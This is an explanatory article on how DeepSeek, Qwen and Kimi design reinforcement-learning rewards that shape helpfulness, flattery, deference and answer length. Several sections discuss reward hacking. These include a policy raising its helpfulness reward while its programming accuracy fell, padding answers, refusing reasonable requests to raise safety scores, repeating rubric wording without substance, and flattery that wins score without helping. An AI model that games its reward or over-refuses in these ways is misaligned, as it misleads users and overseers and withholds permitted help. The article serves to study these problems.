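# How DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 reward helpfulness and style in reinforcement learning

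## How a reward defines a good answer

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are families of large language models from China, developed respectively by the company DeepSeek, a team at the technology group Alibaba, and the start-up Moonshot AI. All three developers publish technical reports on how they train their models, and they let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Many people use these models as chat assistants. Developers shape much of an assistant's style, such as whether it flatters or contradicts the user and how long its answers are, late in training. They score the model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This score is called the reward, and whatever produces it, whether a short program or another language model, determines in practice what counts as a good answer.

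### From pretrained model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet learned to prefer a useful reply to a question over, for example, three more similar questions. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, lists misalignment with human values and weak reasoning among the limits of pretraining alone.

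The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples for V3. For mathematics, code and logic puzzles, it produced the answers with the help of an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older model V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

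A model learns some of its style by imitating examples, before it receives any reward. DeepSeek measured one case by training V2.5 once on short worked solutions and once on solutions that carried over R1's habits of reflecting and checking. Training on the R1-style solutions raised the share of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and nearly doubled the average response length.

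In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model (called the "policy") writes its own answers to prompts, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. V3's prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, less than 0.2%. The share may well be larger for later models. DeepSeek (2026) credits the benchmark results of its newer V4.1-Flash partly to "larger-scale RL post-training".

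The order of training also varies. For V4, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained them with reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists, a technique called distillation. The rewards therefore affected the released model indirectly, through the specialists it learned from.

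### One training step with numbers

DeepSeek's algorithm for V3 and for the V4 specialists is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then works out how each answer did against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

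If a model gives two right and two wrong answers to a mathematics question, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one.

Two mechanisms keep each update small. The first caps how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. With a setting of 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model.

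Suppose we now add 0.1 to the reward of any answer that opens with a compliment. A scoring model trained on people's preferences could learn a similar bonus without anyone intending it.

| Group of four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong, no bonus | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One right and one wrong answer carry a compliment | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
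| All right, no bonus | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All right, two carry a compliment | 1.1, 1.1, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All right, one carries a compliment | 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the mixed group the bonus hardly matters, because correctness still accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without the bonus, the model learns nothing from an all-correct group, because every answer scores zero (strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which implementations treat as zero). With the bonus, answers that include the compliment score +1 and the others score −1, the same values that separated right from wrong earlier. If only one answer includes the compliment, it scores above +1. Shrinking the bonus to 0.01 changes nothing in the last two rows, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size.

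As a policy gets better at mathematics, more of its groups will contain only correct answers, and small preferences about style will decide more of the updates unless the developers remove the easy prompts. A request for a poem has no right answer, so the entire reward is a person's or a model's judgement of quality, and only other preferences can offset a slight preference for compliments.

### Four ways to produce the score

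The simplest way to score an answer is with a rule. For V3, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to some math problems in a box, where a program could check it, and ran solutions to programming problems against test cases. The company used such rules wherever it could because, it said, they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". These checks give a correct answer the same score with or without a compliment in front, so they neither encourage nor discourage flattery.

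Many questions have a definite answer that people can word in several ways. If the question is which gas plants absorb and the reference answer is "carbon dioxide", an exact text match would reject "CO₂". In reference-based grading, a second model judges whether the response agrees with the reference. DeepSeek did this for V3's free-form questions. Because the grader is a language model, the wording around the answer could in principle affect its judgment.

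For open-ended requests the traditional tool is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and no explanation. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

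Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer either answer, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. Wu's example of such a model is Skywork-Reward, whose makers trained it on several sets of human preference labels. Suppose the labelers picked the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would score the more flattering answer about 0.2 higher. That gap is twice the bonus in the table, and GRPO would turn it into a full-sized advantage wherever nothing else separated the answers.

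A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. It can judge without fixed criteria, as when DeepSeek had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions and combined several judgements by vote. It can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the resulting reward as a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight.

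*RankBuffer* (2026) describes one way to get the criteria, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes them before training. It reads a question and seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stay fixed. For a question about a dripping tap, the criteria might be "names the likely cause" (weight 5), "tells the user to shut off the water" (4) and "gives the steps in order" (3). An answer that met the first and last would score 8 out of 12. These criteria give no points for a compliment, but whether one raises the score in practice depends on the judge that applies them.

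For V4, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and used rubrics and a generative reward model to score hard-to-verify tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranks its own answers against a rubric. The distinction between scalar and generative reward models is not always clear. To try to reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek trained V3's reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, but it gives no figures on how well this worked.

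Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the scoring without giving a better answer. Shan and Shao describe three forms it can take under a rubric. A policy can pad its answers where the rubric rewards completeness. It can raise its safety score by refusing reasonable requests, which makes it less helpful. Or it can repeat the rubric's wording, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety without doing anything to ensure it. They treat over-optimisation of an imperfect score as an established finding, but present their account of hacking through a rubric's wording as a synthesis of the literature. Flattery is also reward hacking if it raises the score without helping the user.

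### Flattery, deference and two kinds of length

"Sycophancy" usually covers two behaviours that can occur separately. Flattery is unwarranted praise of the user or the question, and deference is agreement with a false claim or a poor judgement. Suppose a user writes that astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and asks for a photo caption about it. A reply could flatter the user by praising their eye for detail and still correct the mistake, or it could repeat the mistake in a dry caption, which is deference without flattery.

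Researchers can find unearned compliments largely by reading the model's answers. To detect deference, they need to know the correct answer, or ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the model's answer changes.

Rewards also affect flattery and deference differently. If a mathematics prompt contains a user's wrong result, a rule-based check gives 0 to an answer that accepts it, which discourages deference but not compliments. A rubric line that forbids compliments discourages flattery, but the model can still defer to the user's mistake. A low rate of flattery is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will disagree with a user who is wrong.

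Length should likewise be considered separately for the final answer and the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while thinking, before it answers). V4's output separates the two with special markers. DeepSeek trained V4's one non-thinking mode and two thinking modes with a different length penalty for each. A short final answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. The original V3 has no separate trace and puts its working in the answer, so comparing the total output of V3 and V4 would mix answer length with trace length.

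Public claims about length often don't specify whether they refer to answers or reasoning traces. In October 2026 DeepSeek advertised an update of V4.1-Flash as giving "shorter outputs", according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), which could mean either or both. Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs, so a long proof may not be verbose.

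### The models and what their makers disclose

The models that matter here appeared over about two years.

- DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, the date in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). V3.2 followed later in 2025. The V4 report dates from April 2026, going by the reference list of *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026). V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September 2026, and DeepSeek began to redirect requests for the V4 models to it.
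- Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025. *AutoLab* (2026) dates Qwen3.5 to February 2026 and Qwen3.6 to April. Qwen3.8-Max followed on 3 August, as reported in Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026).
- Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, K2.5 in early 2026 and, Xinhua reports, K3 in July 2026. K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and its weights were public by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared.

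Even one of these names can cover several models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), which tested a range of recent models, separately lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a V4 Pro with the suffix 0813 and a V4 Flash with the suffix 0731. A measurement of flattery in one of them may not hold for the others.

Most of what outsiders know about the rewards comes from the developers' own technical reports, which are selective. DeepSeek gives the full GRPO formula for V3, but not the values of its two main settings or the proportions in which it mixed mathematics, writing and role-play. Its V4 report describes rubrics and length penalties but doesn't include any of the rubrics or the size of any penalty. Shan and Shao examined several reports, including those on Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and found the use of rubric-like criteria in such systems "often only partially documented".

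## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: rule-based rewards first, preference scores last

For V3, DeepSeek used rules and reference answers wherever it could check a response. For creative writing and similar requests, a reward model judged quality from the question and answer alone. DeepSeek kept this division for its reasoning model R1, but trained R1 on checkable problems until the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, when it added preference scores. It kept that phase short because it had found that longer training on such scores could lead to reward hacking.

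### A reward model that gives reasons

DeepSeek built V3's reward model from versions of V3 saved after supervised fine-tuning. Its preference data include the reasoning behind each score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims only that this helps reduce reward hacking "in specific tasks", and doesn't name the tasks or explain why the method should work. Presumably, a model that has to give reasons for a score is less likely to favor an answer for its confident tone alone. But it could still justify a high score for a flattering answer with a reason that looks good, such as "The reply engages warmly with the user's idea".

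DeepSeek describes V3's voting on its own open-ended answers as constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles. The company reports much better results in subjective evaluations but gives no figures that isolate the effect. It also says that adding "constitutional inputs" can steer the model in a chosen direction. The report doesn't include these inputs, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them dealt with flattery. DeepSeek also doesn't explain how it divided the judging between V3's votes and the separately trained reward model.

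On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, V3 averaged 87.0, and a majority vote over six judgements raised this to 89.6. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 84.3 to 89.2. On the harder chat comparisons the score rose from 79.8 to 82.6, so the vote still picked the worse answer more than one time in six. Voting helps against random errors, but if V3 is slightly but consistently more likely to pick answers that open with a compliment, all six votes will tend to lean the same way. Such a bias could also affect R1, because DeepSeek used V3 to judge R1's preference data.

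### R1-Zero: correct answers in the right format

DeepSeek described R1's training in a separate report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it later revised. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The *Nature* supplement includes the instructions for the judge model and two experiments on the effects of the rewards.

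Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to see how far rules alone could go. It took V3-Base, the pretrained model behind V3, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. The reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For a mathematics question, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between two tags before the answer.

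DeepSeek did not use neural reward models (trained networks that output a reward) for reasoning tasks. It had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

The preference for rules also affected which problems the models were trained on. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it found them hard to check.

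On AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It was much less convincing as an assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the part meant for the user contained only the final result. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a baseline model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the comparisons after a correction for length. The reward took no account of presentation, so although an answer consisting of one number left no room for flattery, DeepSeek had not aimed for that.

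### Readable reasoning at a small cost in accuracy

For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and first fine-tuned it on several thousand worked examples. It calls the motivation "primarily product-driven", saying that users tend to find reasoning more engaging in the first person. Human annotators therefore rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 thus learned its chatty style by imitation, before any reward was involved. It writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

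Reinforcement learning on checkable problems came next, with one new reward. To stop the reasoning from switching between languages, DeepSeek counted the words of the trace that were in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

If a trace for an English question has 400 words and 392 of them are English, the reward is 0.98. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the loss of 0.02 is trivial next to the full point for a correct answer. But if all four answers in a group are correct and well formatted, and two traces score 1 while two score 0.98, the purely English traces get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as with the compliment bonus.

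DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward by training a small model, with 7 billion parameters, once with the reward and once without it. The reasoning traces stayed consistent with the reward but gradually mixed languages more over roughly 5,000 steps without it. Mathematics results were about the same in both runs, and programming results were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept it anyway, saying that people prefer readable reasoning.

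This result comes from one small model, and some of the difference in programming could be noise. Still, DeepSeek was evidently willing to give up some accuracy for style, and measuring a simple proportion of words was enough to enforce it. DeepSeek mentions no similar penalty on opening compliments, though one would have been easy to write.

For R1, unlike V3, DeepSeek published the settings that keep each update small, and they are loose. With a cap of 10 in this stage, an update could gain from making a good answer up to 11 times as likely, compared with 1.2 times for a cap of 0.2. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so if the policy drifts slowly towards a flaw in the reward, the reference drifts too. Such settings are reasonable when the reward is hard to cheat,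 such as a check that the answer matches a known number, but they offer little protection when the reward is faulty. DeepSeek kept most of them for the stage with preference scores.

### How DeepSeek built the helpfulness score

Before that stage, DeepSeek did another round of supervised fine-tuning, starting again from V3-Base. To get about 600,000 reasoning examples, it sampled answers from the policy it had just trained and kept the correct ones. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some of these came from V3's fine-tuning data.

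DeepSeek then needed a reward for requests that no rule can check. It collected questions that didn't call for reasoning, some from public datasets and some from users who had agreed to share their data, each with two candidate answers. V3 judged every pair four times. DeepSeek randomly assigned the answers to position A or B each time, because a judge model may favor one position regardless of the answer's content. It then averaged the four judgements and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a score difference above 1.

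Reward models easily learn to prefer long answers, so DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the whole dataset. The preferred answer could still be longer in any single pair. This matching removes an average bonus for length but doesn't penalize length.

DeepSeek says that its reward models capture human preferences, but in the procedure it describes, V3 compared the responses. If people like to hear praise, that preference could affect R1 only indirectly, through whatever V3 had learned from its own training.

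The threshold of 1 probably helped against flattery, even if DeepSeek didn't intend it to. V3 gave one of five verdicts: A or B significantly better, A or B slightly better, or a tie. DeepSeek hasn't published how it converted these into numbers. If a slight preference counted as 1 and a significant one as 2, four slight preferences for the same answer would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would drop the pair. Pairs that differed only in an opening compliment would then rarely enter the data.

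Compliments could still raise an answer's score if the better answers in the remaining pairs also happened to be the more complimentary ones. DeepSeek ruled out this kind of coincidence for length but reports no similar check for praise.

DeepSeek trained a scalar reward model on the 66,000 pairs, using R1's architecture with an extra output for a single number. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. The model's scores came without explanations, and DeepSeek replaced such scores with written assessments only in later work. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final answer, which it calls the summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

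DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This model scored the reasoning trace as well as the final answer, so a dangerous instruction in the trace could lower the safety score. Praise for the user in the trace had no direct effect on the helpfulness score, which covered only the final answer.

### Four hundred steps of preference training

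The final stage of reinforcement learning combined all of these rewards. Guo and colleagues give the total for a batch of mixed prompts:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{rule}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each answer presumably gets the language term plus either the reasoning term or the general term, depending on the prompt. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so the reward model contributes a helpfulness score or a safety score, but not both. The helpfulness model could not add to the reward for an answer to a mathematics question, but it accounted for almost all of the difference in reward between answers to a prompt asking for a poem.

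This stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. If each step still covered 32 questions, as in the previous stage, the policy was trained on at most 12,800 questions in those 400 steps. DeepSeek had 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions available.

Those steps seem to have had a large effect. DeepSeek tested intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Arena-Hard, in the table below, is a benchmark like AlpacaEval but with more demanding requests.

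| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base with rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base with a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 with rule-based and language rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base with about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 with all rewards, preference scores last | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

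The step from Dev1 to Dev2, which involved no preference scores, raised the mathematics result by 15 points and moved the two chat benchmarks in opposite directions. In the final stage, mathematics barely changed, while AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. The preference rewards probably account for most of those two gains, but DeepSeek didn't publish results from just before the last 400 steps, so the earlier 1,300 steps may also have contributed.

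The chat scores are harder to interpret than their size suggests. DeepSeek had V3 judge the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but DeepSeek had trained R1 towards much the same criteria. A jump on Arena-Hard therefore shows mainly that R1 got better at satisfying a model judge with those instructions. DeepSeek also points to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, but those votes compare finished models and can't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

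### When the reward rose and programming fell

DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because of an experiment with the helpfulness model. Over about 700 training steps, the average helpfulness reward rose while the policy's success rate on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces fell. The chart's success-rate axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop can't have been much more than eight percentage points. DeepSeek presents this as reward hacking and says systematic biases in the reward model can cause it.

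The chart alone doesn't prove that this happened, though it may well have. Training on everyday requests could also make a policy forget some of its programming skill while its everyday answers improved, in which case the reward would be accurate. To separate the two explanations, DeepSeek would have to ask people whether the high-scoring answers were really better, and it reports no such comparison for this experiment. It also doesn't describe the answers, so we can't tell which flaw in the reward the policy might have exploited. Possibilities include flattery, elaborate formatting and a confident tone.

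*DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable reward models are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. Jordan, an outside researcher, similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that reading preferences suit reward-based training imperfectly because they are subjective, and that such training works far better on mathematics and code.

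Stopping early limits how far a bad preference can shift a policy, but even a slight one affects training from the first step when answers are otherwise equally good. DeepSeek didn't measure how far 400 steps would move a model toward flattery.

### What the judge had to look for

The instructions for V3 as judge are the closest thing to a published definition of a helpful answer from R1. V3 first had to write its own answer to the request, then compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. It then considered whether the candidates were helpful, relevant and concise. An answer is helpful if it responds correctly or follows the instructions, and when a request is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify is better than guessing. An answer is relevant if every part of it fits what the user asked, and concise if it isn't "verbose or excessive". Finally, V3 considered creativity where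 the request called for it and checked whether important information was missing.

These instructions contain nothing about praise, tone or agreement with the user. Under them, a strict judge could mark down "What a wonderful question!" as irrelevant or unnecessary, and a more lenient one could accept it as appropriate. Since the score difference had to exceed 1, such a sentence would seldom have decided a pair.

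The instructions cover deference more fully, at least where facts are concerned. If a user asks for a toast to Napoleon's victory at Waterloo, a judge that has to correct mistakes should prefer the reply that points out that Napoleon lost. But V3 first writes its own answer to the same misleading request. If it accepts the false premise, it will compare the candidates with a deferential answer of its own, and the honest reply may look out of place. When a user wants encouragement for a weak business plan, there may be no factual mistake to correct, and the judge would have to decide for itself whether candor or enthusiasm is more helpful.

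The prompts DeepSeek used to produce example answers are also inconsistent about pleasantries. One, for turning a reasoning trace into a readable solution, requires the response to start with the solution and avoid colloquial language. Another, for simple sums, includes a sample answer to 1 + 2 that begins with "Sure!" and then solves the problem step by step. Neither example flatters the user, but they would teach a model different ways to open a reply.

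The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models assesses whether DeepSeek disclosed a broader policy on model behavior. It gives DeepSeek no credit for disclosing which behaviors are permitted, restricted or prohibited. It does give credit for stating what the model's responses should be like, based on two words, "helpfulness" and "harmlessness".

The published account also describes R1 as of January 2025. In May, DeepSeek moved its reasoning service to an updated version, R1-0528. The change log, which Stanford CRFM reproduces, lists higher benchmark scores, fewer invented facts, better-looking web pages, support for structured output and possibly higher token use on complex tasks. It includes nothing about the rewards, so anyone measuring flattery in R1-0528 can't assume that it was trained with the January reward design.

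## DeepSeek's generative reward models: written principles and critiques

DeepSeek ended R1's preference training after 400 steps because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model. In April 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University described a different kind of reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each request, DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria for a good answer, which the paper calls "principles", critiques the answers against them, and then scores the answers. DeepSeek also used generative reward models to train V3.2 and V4, but has published much less about those.

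### One judgement, step by step

The judge reads a conversation and one or more answers to the last message. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for an expansive review of behavioral neuroscience before an exam, with analogies or metaphors, and there are two answers to compare. The judge begins with four principles and gives each a weight. In paraphrase:

| Principle | Weight |
|---|---|
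| The analogies are deep and inventive, and make hard ideas clear | 30% |
| The review covers the essential material of the course | 30% |
| The explanations are clear and well organized | 20% |
| The answer is engaging and memorable | 20% |

The judge then writes a short critique, crediting the first answer with good coverage and the second with more creative analogies. A program extracts the scores, 8 and 9, from the last line. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The judge picks each overall score itself after stating the weights, and no program computes a weighted sum, so the weights may have little influence on the score.

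The benchmark also labels the second answer as better. A scalar reward model that the researchers trained for comparison scored the first answer higher, 0.47 to 0.32, without any explanation. They present this as a sign that DeepSeek-GRM is more robust, but it's a single example that they selected.

The fourth principle matters for style. The second answer opens with "Certainly! Behavioral neuroscience is a fascinating field", which shows enthusiasm for the subject but doesn't praise the student. Still, a judge looking for an engaging answer could easily give credit for a compliment too. The judge might not write such a principle for a question about tax deadlines.

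This system has no fixed list of DeepSeek's values, because the judge writes new principles for every request and may write different ones if it judges the same request twice. The closest thing to such a list is the scoring prompt, which gives the judge four standing criteria to build on: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. None of them is explicitly about praise, tone or disagreement with the user.

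They could still affect style. An answer with some unnecessary information should get 6 to 8 points for relevance instead of 9 or 10, so a strict judge could mark down an opening compliment. The criterion for detail favors longer answers, with 9 or 10 points for ample detail and 1 or 2 for a very brief answer. If someone asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, "No, it's Canberra" would score poorly for detail. R1's judge had to consider whether an answer was concise, but this prompt has no such criterion. An answer with factual errors can still get 6 to 8 points for usefulness if its overall direction is right.

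### Training a judge to write useful principles

Asking a model to write principles before it judges doesn't reliably help. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 76.1% of RewardBench's harder chat comparisons without principles and in 75.9% with its own. When the researchers kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to the correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. With Google's Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The final figure for each model is probably too high, because the researchers used the correct verdicts to select the principles. But the experiment suggested that good principles help and that a judge needs training to write them.

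The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two phases. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the format by imitation. The researchers had an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, judge each set of answers three times. The best answer in each set was already labelled. They discarded every judgement that disagreed with the label, and dropped the question as too easy if all three judgements matched it. They also ran the model with a hint that named the best answer, and again kept only judgements that matched the label. This produced 186,000 judgements, which they mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples to fine-tune Gemma-2-27B.

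A model given the verdict as a hint can reach it without examining the answers. The researchers noticed that some of the critiques written with hints took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

In the second phase, the judge itself becomes the policy. It writes four judgements for each of 237,000 items, and GRPO makes the successful ones more likely. For two or more answers, the reward for a judgement is

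$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer labeled best gets the highest score, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the judge scores a single answer to a checkable question, it must give 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it's wrong. The judge receives a reward of +1 if its score is right and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the label favors the second of two answers. Scores of 8 and 9 earn +1, and so do scores of 2 and 10, while 8 and 8 earn −1. The judge therefore learns which answer to rank higher, but gets no feedback on how far apart the scores should be. It also gets no direct feedback on its principles, since any principle is rewarded if it leads the judge to score the favored answer higher.

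DeepSeek's values, or those of whoever labeled the data, enter through the labels. These came from DeepSeek's internal data and from public collections, including UltraFeedback, which relies on feedback from AI models. If labelers slightly preferred flattering answers, principles such as "the tone is warm and encouraging" would earn the judge more reward. The principles would then reproduce the labelers' taste while looking like independent reasoning.

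The researchers penalized the judge for moving away from its reference model much more heavily than DeepSeek penalized R1. They tried four penalty weights, and the highest, 0.08, gave the most stable results, compared with the 0.001 used for R1. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, including ordinary chat.

### Votes and a second model to filter them

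A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each run and reach different scores. The researchers shuffle the answers, sample several judgements and add up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgement $j$, and $k$ is the number of judgements. With eight judgements, the total ranges from 8 to 80, which allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10.

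Some judgements are simply bad, so the researchers trained another model, the meta reward model, to estimate whether a judgement is correct. They sum only the judgements it rates highest, by default the better half. In one example, two programs are meant to compute a number sequence and only the second is right:

| Judgement | First program | Second program | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
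| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum of all three | 20 | 27 | |
| Sum of judgements 2 and 3 | 12 | 19 | |

According to the first judgement, both programs contain a mistake, but the second program has none. The meta reward model gave that judgement a very low rating. Filtering doesn't change the winner here, but it would if most of the judgements were bad.

The meta reward model is a scalar model, which outputs a number without reasons, so DeepSeek-GRM's best results depend partly on the kind of model it was supposed to improve on. Because the meta reward model's training labels come from the same preference data as DeepSeek-GRM's, the meta reward model can filter out isolated bad judgements but has no independent way to detect a bias that the labels share.

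### How often the judge was right

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on three main benchmarks. RewardBench has pairs of answers in chat, safety and reasoning. PPE has one part based on people's votes and another in which one of the two answers is objectively correct. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and sometimes has more than two answers to compare. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model picked the best answer.

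| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, people's votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

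The scalar model, which had the same base model and nearly the same preference data, did better than DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE but much worse on RMB. It was weakest at choosing the most harmless of several answers, where it was right 33.6% of the time, against 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. These results support the paper's conclusion that DeepSeek-GRM performs more evenly across domains. A reward model that better predicts people's votes may also reward flattery, since voters may like compliments.

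The correctness column is the most worrying for deference, because a judge that often prefers wrong answers can't consistently penalize one that accepts a user's false claim. With a single judgement, DeepSeek-GRM preferred the right answer to a wrong one in 59.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Without a reference answer, 32 filtered votes raised accuracy only to 63.2%. Supplying the reference raised it to 91.6%, which fits DeepSeek's habit of using references and rules wherever it can.

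The principles do seem to help. Removing them lowered the average from 69.9 to 67.5 without voting, and from 70.6 to 68.0 with eight votes. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard chat comparisons also rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used principles from DeepSeek-GRM. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7 even without the first phase's sampled judgements. Less predictably, removing the mathematics data from training cut accuracy on the hard chat comparisons from 78.3% to 70.4%.

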